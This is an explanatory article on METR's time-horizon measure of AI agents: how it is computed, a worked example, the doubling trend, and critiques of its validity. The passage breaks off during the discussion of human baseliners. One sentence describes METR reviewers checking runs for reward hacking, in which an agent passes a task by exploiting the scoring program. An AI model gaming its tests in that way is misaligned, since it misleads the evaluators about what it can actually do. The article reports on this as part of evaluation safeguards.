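# The time-horizon measure of AI agents and the objections to its validity

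## How the time horizon is defined and computed

The time horizon measures the ability of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. It is the task length at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and the probability is 50 percent unless otherwise stated. An agent with a time horizon of two hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

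METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates other organisations' AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) computed horizons for models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's graph of horizons against release dates has since become one of the most cited graphs of AI progress. Critics dispute almost every step in producing it.

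### Why METR wanted a common scale

AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by percentage. Kwa and colleagues objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial tasks with little economic value, and that the makers of some keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which biases comparisons with people. Their most important objection for tracking progress over a long period is that models now quickly reach the top of each new benchmark, after which its scores no longer distinguish one model from the next.

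In the researchers' own data, GPT-2 passed 40 percent of the shortest tasks, single actions that take a person a few seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six years later, passed all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 58 percent of the main set of longer tasks, while the researchers entered zero for GPT-2 because even the much stronger GPT-3 had passed none. A benchmark that suits one of these models is therefore useless for the other. Percentages also don't show how far apart models are in ability, only their order. A rise from 40 to 50 percent may reflect a small gain or a very large one, depending on which questions lie in between. And nobody can forecast how the AI systems of 2027 or 2035 will score on benchmarks that do not exist yet, a difficulty central to the explainer *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*.

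Human time avoids this problem because it puts tasks from any benchmark on the same scale, whether they take three seconds or eight hours. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to Richard Ngo, who proposed in 2023 to describe general AI systems by the length of time over which they outperform human experts. METR's launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains that METR chose task length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for any single step. There was also a policy motive. Many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to what their models can do, and they need a measure that does not become obsolete every year.

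### From tasks to a success curve

The procedure begins with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that vary widely in how long they take people. The original suite (TH1) had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent must infer from examples the rules that convert one set of data files into another, and write a program that applies them. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Each task comes with instructions, often some starting files, and a program that scores the result. METR has since enlarged the suite, first as TH1.1 in January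 2026 and then with much longer tasks in the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

A task in this sense has to be one coherent piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its measurements, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system for many hours is a single long task, because each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

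Next, METR pays skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one baseliner needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it predicts the success of AI models better, since the times of attempts at the same task are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks in the original suite, the researchers estimated the human time themselves. The later steps treat all these times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) removes this simplification in a re-analysis.

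The agents then attempt the tasks. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. METR first tests scaffolds on a separate small set of tasks, so that a poor choice does not hide what the model can do. It then runs the agent on the whole suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text processed. Each task needs several runs because the same agent may pass it once and fail it the next time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR's later evaluations use six independent runs per task, about a thousand in all, and take at least one to two weeks per model.

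Every run counts as either a pass or a fail. Many tasks have answers that are right or wrong. Others are scored on a continuous scale, and for these METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, with no partial credit for runs that fall short. The threshold is usually the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach, but for the original suite's seven eight-hour tasks in machine-learning research it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the continuous scores, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours. They judged this too generous, because an average score of one half is easier to get than a human-level result half the time. Before scores become final, METR reviewers check for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

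What remains for each agent is a table with the human time of every task and the runs passed and failed. To this METR fits a success curve, a line that gives the agent's probability of success at each human time. The model behind the curve is short:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success; they are zero when p is one half, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower. The intercept a is the log-odds on a task whose human time is one unit (one minute, if t is in minutes). The slope b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The larger b is, the more abruptly the agent goes from passing nearly every task to failing nearly every task as the human time increases.

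To find the horizon, set the log-odds to zero. Then a = b · log₂(t), and therefore

50 percent time horizon = 2^(a/b)

Kwa and colleagues write the same model in terms of the horizon h, as p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ converts log-odds to a probability. With base-2 logarithms, β = b and log₂ h = a/b.

Logistic regression finds the a and b that make the recorded passes and failures most probable, with a small penalty on extreme values. The suite contains families of closely related tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Each task in a family of n therefore gets the weight 1/√n, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

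The method borrows from the item-response models of educational testing, which use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. METR estimates only the ability and fixes the difficulty of each task in advance, as the logarithm of the human time. An agent's horizon therefore does not depend on which other agents METR has tested, and it comes out in minutes or hours instead of an abstract score that someone has to convert. But the method relies on a strong assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from two minutes to four adds as much difficulty as going from two hours to four. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) spells out this assumption and then relaxes it.

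### A worked example

METR publishes both a 50 percent and an 80 percent horizon, which are enough to determine the curve's two parameters, a and b. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR's figures on TH1 imply a = 3.31 and b = 0.405, with t in minutes. The 50 percent horizon is 2^(a/b) = 2^8.17, or about 289 minutes (4 hours and 49 minutes). For a one-hour task, log₂(60) is 5.91, so the log-odds of success are 3.31 − 0.405 × 5.91 = 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 71 percent.

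| Human time | Log-odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.96 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 0.92 | 71% |
| 2 hours | 0.51 | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.30 | 43% |
| 40 hours | −1.24 | 22% |

The curve is shallow, with each doubling of human time cutting the odds of success by only a third. The agent's success rate therefore falls from 71 percent on a one-hour task to 22 percent on a 40-hour task. The 22 percent figure is a projection, because the longest task in the original suite had a human time of 30 hours.

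A shallow curve makes the horizon sensitive to small errors. If the agent had done slightly worse everywhere, so that a was 3.11 instead of 3.31, its success rate on one-hour tasks would drop from about 71 to 67 percent, and its horizon would drop from 289 minutes to about 205. A few tasks that happen to be easy or hard for the agent can shift the horizon this much, which is why METR attaches a wide interval to it. METR computes the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95 percent interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limits that METR (2026) published in January, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

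### From single horizons to a trend

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis so that every doubling takes up the same height. It then fits a straight line to the frontier models, those that were among the best when they came out. A straight line on this graph means exponential growth. If the line rises by d doublings per day, the best agents' horizon doubles every 1/d days. The 2025 paper reports a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days; later estimates are shorter.

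That interval is far narrower than the intervals around single models because the models' errors tend to move together. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI agents given their human time, the horizons of all the models come out too long, which raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the doubling time more than the horizon of any one model. The January 2026 note repeats the point, explaining that they had set out to measure the long-run trend and that the data cannot settle whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. The argument works only for errors that affect all the models about equally. If a suite's long tasks were easier than their human times imply, for example, the suite would favour the recent models and make the line too steep.

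### What the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human needs for the task, so a horizon of five hours does not mean that an agent can work unattended for five hours. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person, partly because they write code in one go and have to look up fewer things. In the January note, Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50 percent success rate.

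An agent with a five-hour horizon also fails some shorter tasks. On the curve above, Claude Opus 4.5 fails 29 percent of one-hour tasks and 12 percent of ten-minute ones. These percentages are averages over very different tasks. METR examined a GPT-5 agent, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent passed about a third of the tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. So on a particular two-hour task, an agent is often almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, and its horizon doesn't show which. Whether a 50 percent success rate is useful depends on how easily the user can check the result. Where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, Kwa estimates that automation is worthwhile only at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

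METR also rejects reading the horizon as the share of jobs automated, as if an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do anybody's working day. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline were new to each task, so they worked at about the speed of a new hire or freelance contractor, and someone who knows the project well may need much less time. Jobs consist largely of work that involves other people and has no automatic score. The suite covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method elsewhere, horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

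Such misreadings are common enough that METR's own staff complain about them. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in many ways.

### Who relies on the graph

Forecasters use the time-horizon measure most directly. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Individual researchers use it to check their expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen some reason to expect very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by that August. No model came close to eight hours, and he concluded that progress had been faster than the historical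 rate, but not by much. In policy, Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks.

The measure has a larger audience outside research, and that audience reads more into the trend line. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, that AI companies compete over their scores, and that chief executives have changed strategy because they expect that AI may replace whole departments. It also cites the critic Nathan Witkin, who argued in January 2026 that the method's flaws make it nearly useless.

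### The premises behind the graph

Two terms from measurement theory help to sort the disputes over the time horizon. Construct validity is whether a number measures what it is taken to measure. The time horizon is meant to measure how long and demanding a piece of work an agent can complete, and it would lack construct validity if it mostly reflected something else, such as the agent's familiarity with the kinds of task that test-makers like. External validity is whether results on the test tasks hold for tasks outside the test. A suite could rank agents perfectly on self-contained programming problems and still be a poor guide to how well they would do a programming team's work. Naam questions external validity in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from internal OpenAI and Google data that real work is messier than the suite's tasks and that AI agents' time horizons on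 real work are far shorter.

Anyone who takes the graph as a record of what AI agents can do, and as a guide to what they will do next, accepts six premises:

1. Human time tracks difficulty. If some ten-hour tasks are easier for AI agents than some ten-minute ones, and there are many of them, a curve over human time mixes unlike things.
2. METR measured human time well. An error of the same proportion on all tasks moves every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time alone, but one that grows with the length of the task changes the doubling time as well.
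3. The tasks are a fair sample of the work that people have in mind when they quote the number.
4. A pass means that the agent did the work, to a standard that someone who needed it done would accept.
5. The threshold is meaningful, so that success half the time is a sensible point at which to compare agents whose curves may have different slopes.
6. The trend continues. The straight line describes models that already exist, and a forecast needs a reason to expect that the next ones will fall on it.

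## Human time as a measure of how hard a task is for AI

METR uses the time a task takes people to measure how hard it is for AI. This needs a justification, because different things are hard for people and for language models. The usual justification is that human time is a rough count of the steps in a task. A job that takes a skilled person eight hours generally contains more separate things to get right than one that takes ten minutes. If an agent has some chance of going wrong at each step and cannot always recover, its chance of finishing falls as the number of steps grows.

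### Steps, errors and length

If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a ten-step task 82 percent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power), a 34-step task about half the time and a 100-step task 13 percent of the time. Halving its failure rate per step to 1 percent doubles the length it completes half the time, to 69 steps. The philosopher Toby Ord has modelled AI agents this way, as having a half-life. On this account, METR's exponential trend does not require sudden leaps in ability, because the horizon doubles every seven months if developers halve the failure rate per step every seven months.

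METR's data only loosely match a constant failure rate per step, which would make the log-odds of success fall by nearly 1 for each doubling of human time around the 50 percent point. For Claude Opus 4.5, they fall by only 0.4. This is probably because tasks with the same human time vary considerably in the number and difficulty of their steps, and because agents fix some of their mistakes.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, describes the intuition as the number of actions a task requires, though he finds this hard to turn into a definition. He also explains why METR did not follow the many AI tests that rank tasks by how few people can do them. Rein had earlier worked on GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, and models soon answered most of them. They could also solve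 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on rare expertise would rate the olympiad problems as much harder than the errands, when the errands are harder for these models. METR therefore tries to remove expertise from the measure by timing only people who already have the relevant skills.

On METR's own suite, models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, as expected. Kwa and colleagues averaged all the models' success rates on each task and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in these averages (R² is 0.83 in their graph and about 0.80 in their text). This figure is high partly because the human times run from one second to 30 hours, a ratio of about 100,000, and over such a range even a crude measure of task size would predict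 a good deal of the variation. Averaging over models also raises the figure by removing the differences between them. Human time predicts success much less well among tasks of about the same length, and Kwa and colleagues note that such tasks vary widely in difficulty for models.

Largely the same tasks are hard for different models. Their successes across tasks correlate at about 0.73 on average, so tasks have something like a common difficulty for AI. Human time captures part of that difficulty, and messiness captures some of the rest. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Rein told AXRP that METR would like to find more such predictors, but that messiness ratings depend heavily on the rater. One of his colleagues would call none of METR's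 tasks messy, since they all state what to do and are scored automatically.

### Tasks whose length misleads

Some tasks take people a long time only because there is a lot of work to do. *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus and Davis, 2025) gives the example of counting the words in a passage, which METR's launch graph placed at about two minutes, though the time depends almost entirely on the passage's length. For decades, the Unix operating system has included a program that does this nearly flawlessly, but early versions of GPT failed on a passage of a dozen words. The task is therefore much easier for an agent that writes a small program than for one that tries to count by itself, although the human time is the same. METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, which excludes the clearest cases, but a coherent task can still contain hours of routine work.

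Other tasks are short only for the few people who know how to do them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this problem with Rein. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who has learned how. Because METR counts only successful attempts, the two tasks come out about equally long, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants this result, since other benchmarks already measure expertise. His reply is reasonable for expertise found in textbooks, which language models have read, but weaker for tasks that depend on an uncommon idea. For example, one of METR's tasks asks for two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Rein conceded that this task depends more on knowing which published attack to adapt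 than on carrying out a long series of actions.

As an extreme case, Gregory Lewis (2026) asks in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* what the time horizon would be for discovering general relativity in 1915 as an average physicist. Most physicists would never have discovered it. If nobody in the timed group can finish a task, it has no human time, however few steps its solution has.

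A task can also take a person a long time because they lack background knowledge. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* makes this its main objection, pointing out that METR chose tasks that need little background and gave them to people without any, whereas most software development happens in projects that the developers know well. Kwa and colleagues studied a small set of real changes to METR's own code and found that contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. The AI agents' performance was close to what the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

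This result supports METR's method in one respect. An agent usually starts a project knowing as little about it as a contractor does, so the contractor's time is the better predictor of its success. But the hours on the graph are then a newcomer's hours. On work like METR's own, an agent that matches newcomers at two hours would match a maintainer at between 7 and 24 minutes. The choice of people may also affect the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The human times for that benchmark were estimates for engineers who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate the time contractors would need by more on easy tasks than on hard ones, which would widen the range of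 task lengths and make progress look faster.

### Objections to the vertical axis

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, praise the care that went into METR's tasks but argue that the vertical axis of the graph makes little sense. The time a person needs to answer a question depends on its length, the reasoning involved, the person's knowledge of the subject and the tools at hand, and Marcus and Davis do not believe that a 50 percent success rate can track all of this with any precision. They consider GPT-4's four-minute horizon arbitrary. They think that someone could assemble one set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another set that take 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would pass half of each. They also ask where songwriting would fit on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard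 Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

The example of the two sets of tasks is sound. A horizon describes an agent's performance on a particular suite, so "four minutes" is incomplete without naming the suite. The example is a weaker objection to comparisons between agents, because METR gives them all the same tasks, and a different mixture would change all their horizons, though not necessarily by the same factor. The songwriting example is a good reason not to apply the graph to songwriting. Whether human time predicts success on software tasks is an empirical question, and there the correlation is strong. Marcus and Davis have a stronger argument when they say that the graph cannot show which particular questions AI will be able to answer, or when.

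Lewis accepts that the measurements are correct but disputes what people infer from their size. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which each unit stands for the same amount. Somebody who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four, but nobody would call them 50 percent better. Lewis holds that none of the existing measures of AI capability, including the time horizon, is an interval scale, even though minutes are equal units of time.

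Lewis's main evidence is that METR's horizon is close to an exponential function of the raw score, the share of tasks that a model passes. The horizon doubles with about every six percentage points of raw score. Every model attempts the whole suite, so the number of passes nearly fixes a model's estimated ability, which METR expresses as the logarithm of a time. Roughly linear gains in score thus become exponential gains in hours. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long people take. When a task gets a fixed amount harder for a person, the time it takes is multiplied by some factor, and a less able person needs a roughly constant multiple of a more able person's time. In support of this, research has found that the times people take on test questions are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. It would follow that a child learning multiplication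 and a doctoral student in mathematics are many doublings apart in time without being that far apart in ability.

Reading the hours as amounts of capability also gives odd results. The horizon rose from just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. Because that gain is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, a literal reading would make one version update a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80 percent horizon, the update equals only 40 percent of all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe. Any steady exponential growth has this effect. If the horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months always add more to it than all the time before them.

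Lewis admits that this is partly a matter of taste. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so it is not absurd to call an agent twice as useful if it can do tasks twice as long. His objection also does not apply to a forecaster who asks only when agents will complete month-long tasks and makes no claim about how much more capable they will be by then. Such a forecaster still has to show that something important happens when agents can complete tasks of that length, and Lewis doubts that anyone has.

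The horizon is also, arguably, mostly a measure of training data. On this view, an agent's failure rate per step is the share of steps in a field that the model has not yet learned to do, and longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to include one of those steps. The share shrinks as the model trains on more examples resembling the steps it will face. Developers have increased their training data roughly exponentially, which would make the failure rate fall and the horizon rise exponentially too. Software is especially favourable because a computer can check a program, so developers can generate practice examples in bulk. Marcus and Davis suspect something similar when they point to the extra training data that developers direct at software benchmarks. Fields without such data would then see much slower progress, and the software trend would slow once developers could no longer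 expand their data and computing power at the same rate.

The argument is plausible, but the link between data and failure rate is a conjecture that has not been measured directly. The argument also doesn't easily explain why the same model does better when it has longer to reason, with no new training. It is compatible with the premise about human time, since it also requires long tasks to contain more steps. If the argument is right, though, a rising horizon in software is weak evidence about other work.

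### A curve in place of the straight line

METR's method requires AI difficulty to have a straight-line relation to the logarithm of human time, not just a correlation with it. When Lewis altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25 percent because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50 percent line at a shorter task length. This suggests a problem, since passing more tasks should not lower an agent's measured ability. Lewis attributes it to combining 66 single-step tasks of under a minute with longer software tasks, which seem to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

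Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the straight line directly in October 2026. They used METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their baseline was a version of METR's method in which all the systems share one slope. Alexander Barry had found in work for METR that this version predicts better than separate slopes, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed it on 11 of 12 measures. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

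log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂ t)

Here a differs between AI systems, b is the same for all of them, and f is a monotone spline. A spline is a smooth curve made of several pieces, and monotone means that it never decreases, so a longer task can never count as easier. If f is a straight line, the formula is the baseline. METR had tried splines without success, but had fitted a separate one for each system. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a single f from all the systems at once.

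A second version adds an item-response model, which estimates each task's difficulty for AI, θ, from which systems pass it. The model treats θ as f(log₂ t), where t is human time, plus one deviation shared by the task family and another for the individual task. It also allows for the tendency of a system's repeated runs on the same task to agree. In this version, f converts human time to AI difficulty, and the deviations show how far individual tasks differ from that conversion.

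A more flexible curve can fit its own data better without predicting better, so the models have to be tested on other data. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group with models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Two of the other scores depend only on the 50 and 80 percent horizons. With three ways of weighting the tasks, there were 12 comparisons, and both new models had better average scores than the baseline in all of them. The gain came mostly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems the uncertainty is too large to show a difference, and for the strongest ones the old and new curves are nearly the same.

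The fitted f is close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it is almost flat. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on METR's graph. A straight line doesn't capture the flat stretch, so it estimates horizons poorly for systems that fall there. Some of the horizons estimated with f lie outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

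GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes falls in this range, where a small change in ability moves the horizon by many minutes. It is therefore a good choice for Marcus and Davis's example of an arbitrary number. Their broader claim is weaker, because Nguyen and Fithian find that human time strongly predicts AI difficulty across the whole suite.

### An ability that is not quite a time

Nguyen and Fithian next set the hours aside and looked at a, the ability that their second model assigns to each system. Psychologists call such values Rasch abilities, after an item-response model in which all test questions separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Because these abilities have no natural unit, Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them with the formula 2^(u + v·a), choosing the constants u and v to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons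 almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than the new model's own horizons did.

The reason is the conversion from ability to human time. In the straight-line model, the logarithm of the horizon is a/b. In the spline model, the horizon is the human time at which f reaches a/b, and the flat stretch distorts this conversion. The abilities hardly change, because they are estimated from all the tasks and the flat stretch affects only some of them. METR's graph may thus measure a real ability, with the systems correctly ordered and sensibly spaced, even though the values in minutes and hours are partly wrong. This matters little for judging whether one system is ahead of another, but the data barely support a claim that a 2023 system could do fifteen-minute tasks and not half-hour ones.

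The figure of 0.996 shows that METR's estimates are robust to the choice of statistical model, but not that the ability extends beyond the suite. Both sets of estimates come from the same passes and failures on the same tasks, and if Lewis is right that the raw score almost determines the result, any reasonable method would have given similar numbers. Nguyen and Fithian also do not address the exponential trend, since their models do not use release dates.

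They treat the time horizon as one case of a general method, which they call capability anchoring: taking an abstract ability and expressing it in a familiar unit attached to the tasks. Their checklist for judging whether the result has construct validity has five questions:

1. Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that an AI system that solves them is capable in the sense that people care about?
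2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability enough, or would a richer model fit clearly better?
3. Does the unit have an objective meaning, the same for every task, and have the researchers measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict how difficult the tasks are for AI systems?
5. Does an equal step in the unit mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

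Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer to the first three questions is yes, though most critics have focused on those. They test only the last two, which they call predictiveness and comparability. METR's suite does well on predictiveness overall but fails on comparability for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Both results could change for longer tasks. Their longest task took 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect f to stay straight beyond that. The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 therefore need the same test, because a second flat stretch in f would make horizons jump with little gain in ability.

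### Work outside METR's suite

Human time predicts AI success much less well on tasks from ordinary jobs. METR had found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues looked for the relationship across most of the American economy in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, kept those where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, and had GPT-5 write short, self-contained examples. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take and rated five models' answers to it from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or above, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits, counted as a success. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 41 models and about 60,000 ratings.

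Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, against 1.08 in METR's data. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53 percent of ten-hour tasks at the first rate and 34 percent at the second. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each of 22 job families. In half of them, including legal work and most health care, they could not distinguish the slope from zero. Computer and mathematical jobs had one of the steeper slopes, but at −0.29 it was still much shallower than METR's, so the difference between software and other work does not fully explain the gap.

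Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for why METR's curve is steeper than theirs. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that almost every recent model passes, but dropping the shortest tasks only reduced METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in people's time estimates flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to produce the whole gap. Fitting each model separately did not produce steep curves. Mertens and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that METR's tasks are of a different kind, more deterministic, such as finding one particular bug.

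In their formal model, the number of critical steps, all of which have to go right, grows with human time T as T^γ. The number of these steps an agent can complete before its first fatal mistake varies between attempts with a spread of σ. The slope of the success curve is then −γ/σ. A flat curve means either that longer tasks add few critical steps or that the number an agent can complete varies widely between attempts. A market report may take four times as long as a memo without having more critical steps, because a weak paragraph on page two does not make page nine wrong. A bug at the start of a program, however, often makes it fail at the end.

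The study's format may account for some of the flatness, however. The prompts ran to about 150 words and contained all the information needed, the models had no files or software to work with, and their answers could not exceed 700 words. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should hurt performance on long tasks most and so make the curve steeper. But when the prompt supplies everything, the model skips the information gathering that takes up much of a long job, and the human time estimate may still include it. Except in a small pilot, the raters also gave their estimates after reading the models' answers. Still, the study does establish that the steep fall in METR's data is not a general law about AI and long work.

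A flat curve also makes the doubling time misleading. The doubling time is the slope of the curve (the fall in the log-odds of success per doubling of human time) divided by the yearly rise in the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues found that success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60 percent to above 70 percent between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, a rise in the log-odds of about 0.36 a year. This gives a doubling time of 2.7 months with their slope, shorter than METR's, but almost 11 months with METR's slope. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates at a fixed task length. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

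### A scale without human time

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures capability without using human time. It uses an item-response model to combine the scores of about 200 AI models on about 50 benchmarks, though most of the models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α · (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. All three come from the scores, so Epoch can include any benchmark with published results without timing people on it. But the resulting number is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Its zero point and unit size are conventions, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed them.

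The index rises roughly in a straight line over time, while the time horizon curves upwards. Lewis thinks they show the same trend on different scales, as the logarithm of the horizon correlates well with the index. He sees no more reason to treat the index's intervals as equal than the horizon's. The index's spacing depends on the assumption that score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, and in Epoch's own comparison a straight line, cut off at zero and one, fitted the benchmark data just as well (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). An early version of the index put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the later step. Epoch suggested that sparse data on the older models might be to blame, but Lewis thinks the intervals were never reliable.

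The two measures also both show an acceleration in 2024, but Lewis warns against treating this as independent confirmation. Developers released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, at about the same time as benchmark makers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and the move from METR's single-step tasks to its longer ones may have had a similar effect on the horizon. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look much the same.

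Lewis would rather judge AI by concrete quantities that people care about for their own sake, such as revenue, employment or security incidents. These are hard to extrapolate too. One reader replied that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

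## How the human times were measured

METR fits its success curves as if each task's human time were exact, so any error in that time carries over to the horizon. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues measured times for 148 tasks from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

### Who the baseliners were and what they earned

Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The people timed on HCAST tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating and threw out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Of about 460 attempts, 286 succeeded and passed these checks, an average of three to four per HCAST task with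 a measured time.

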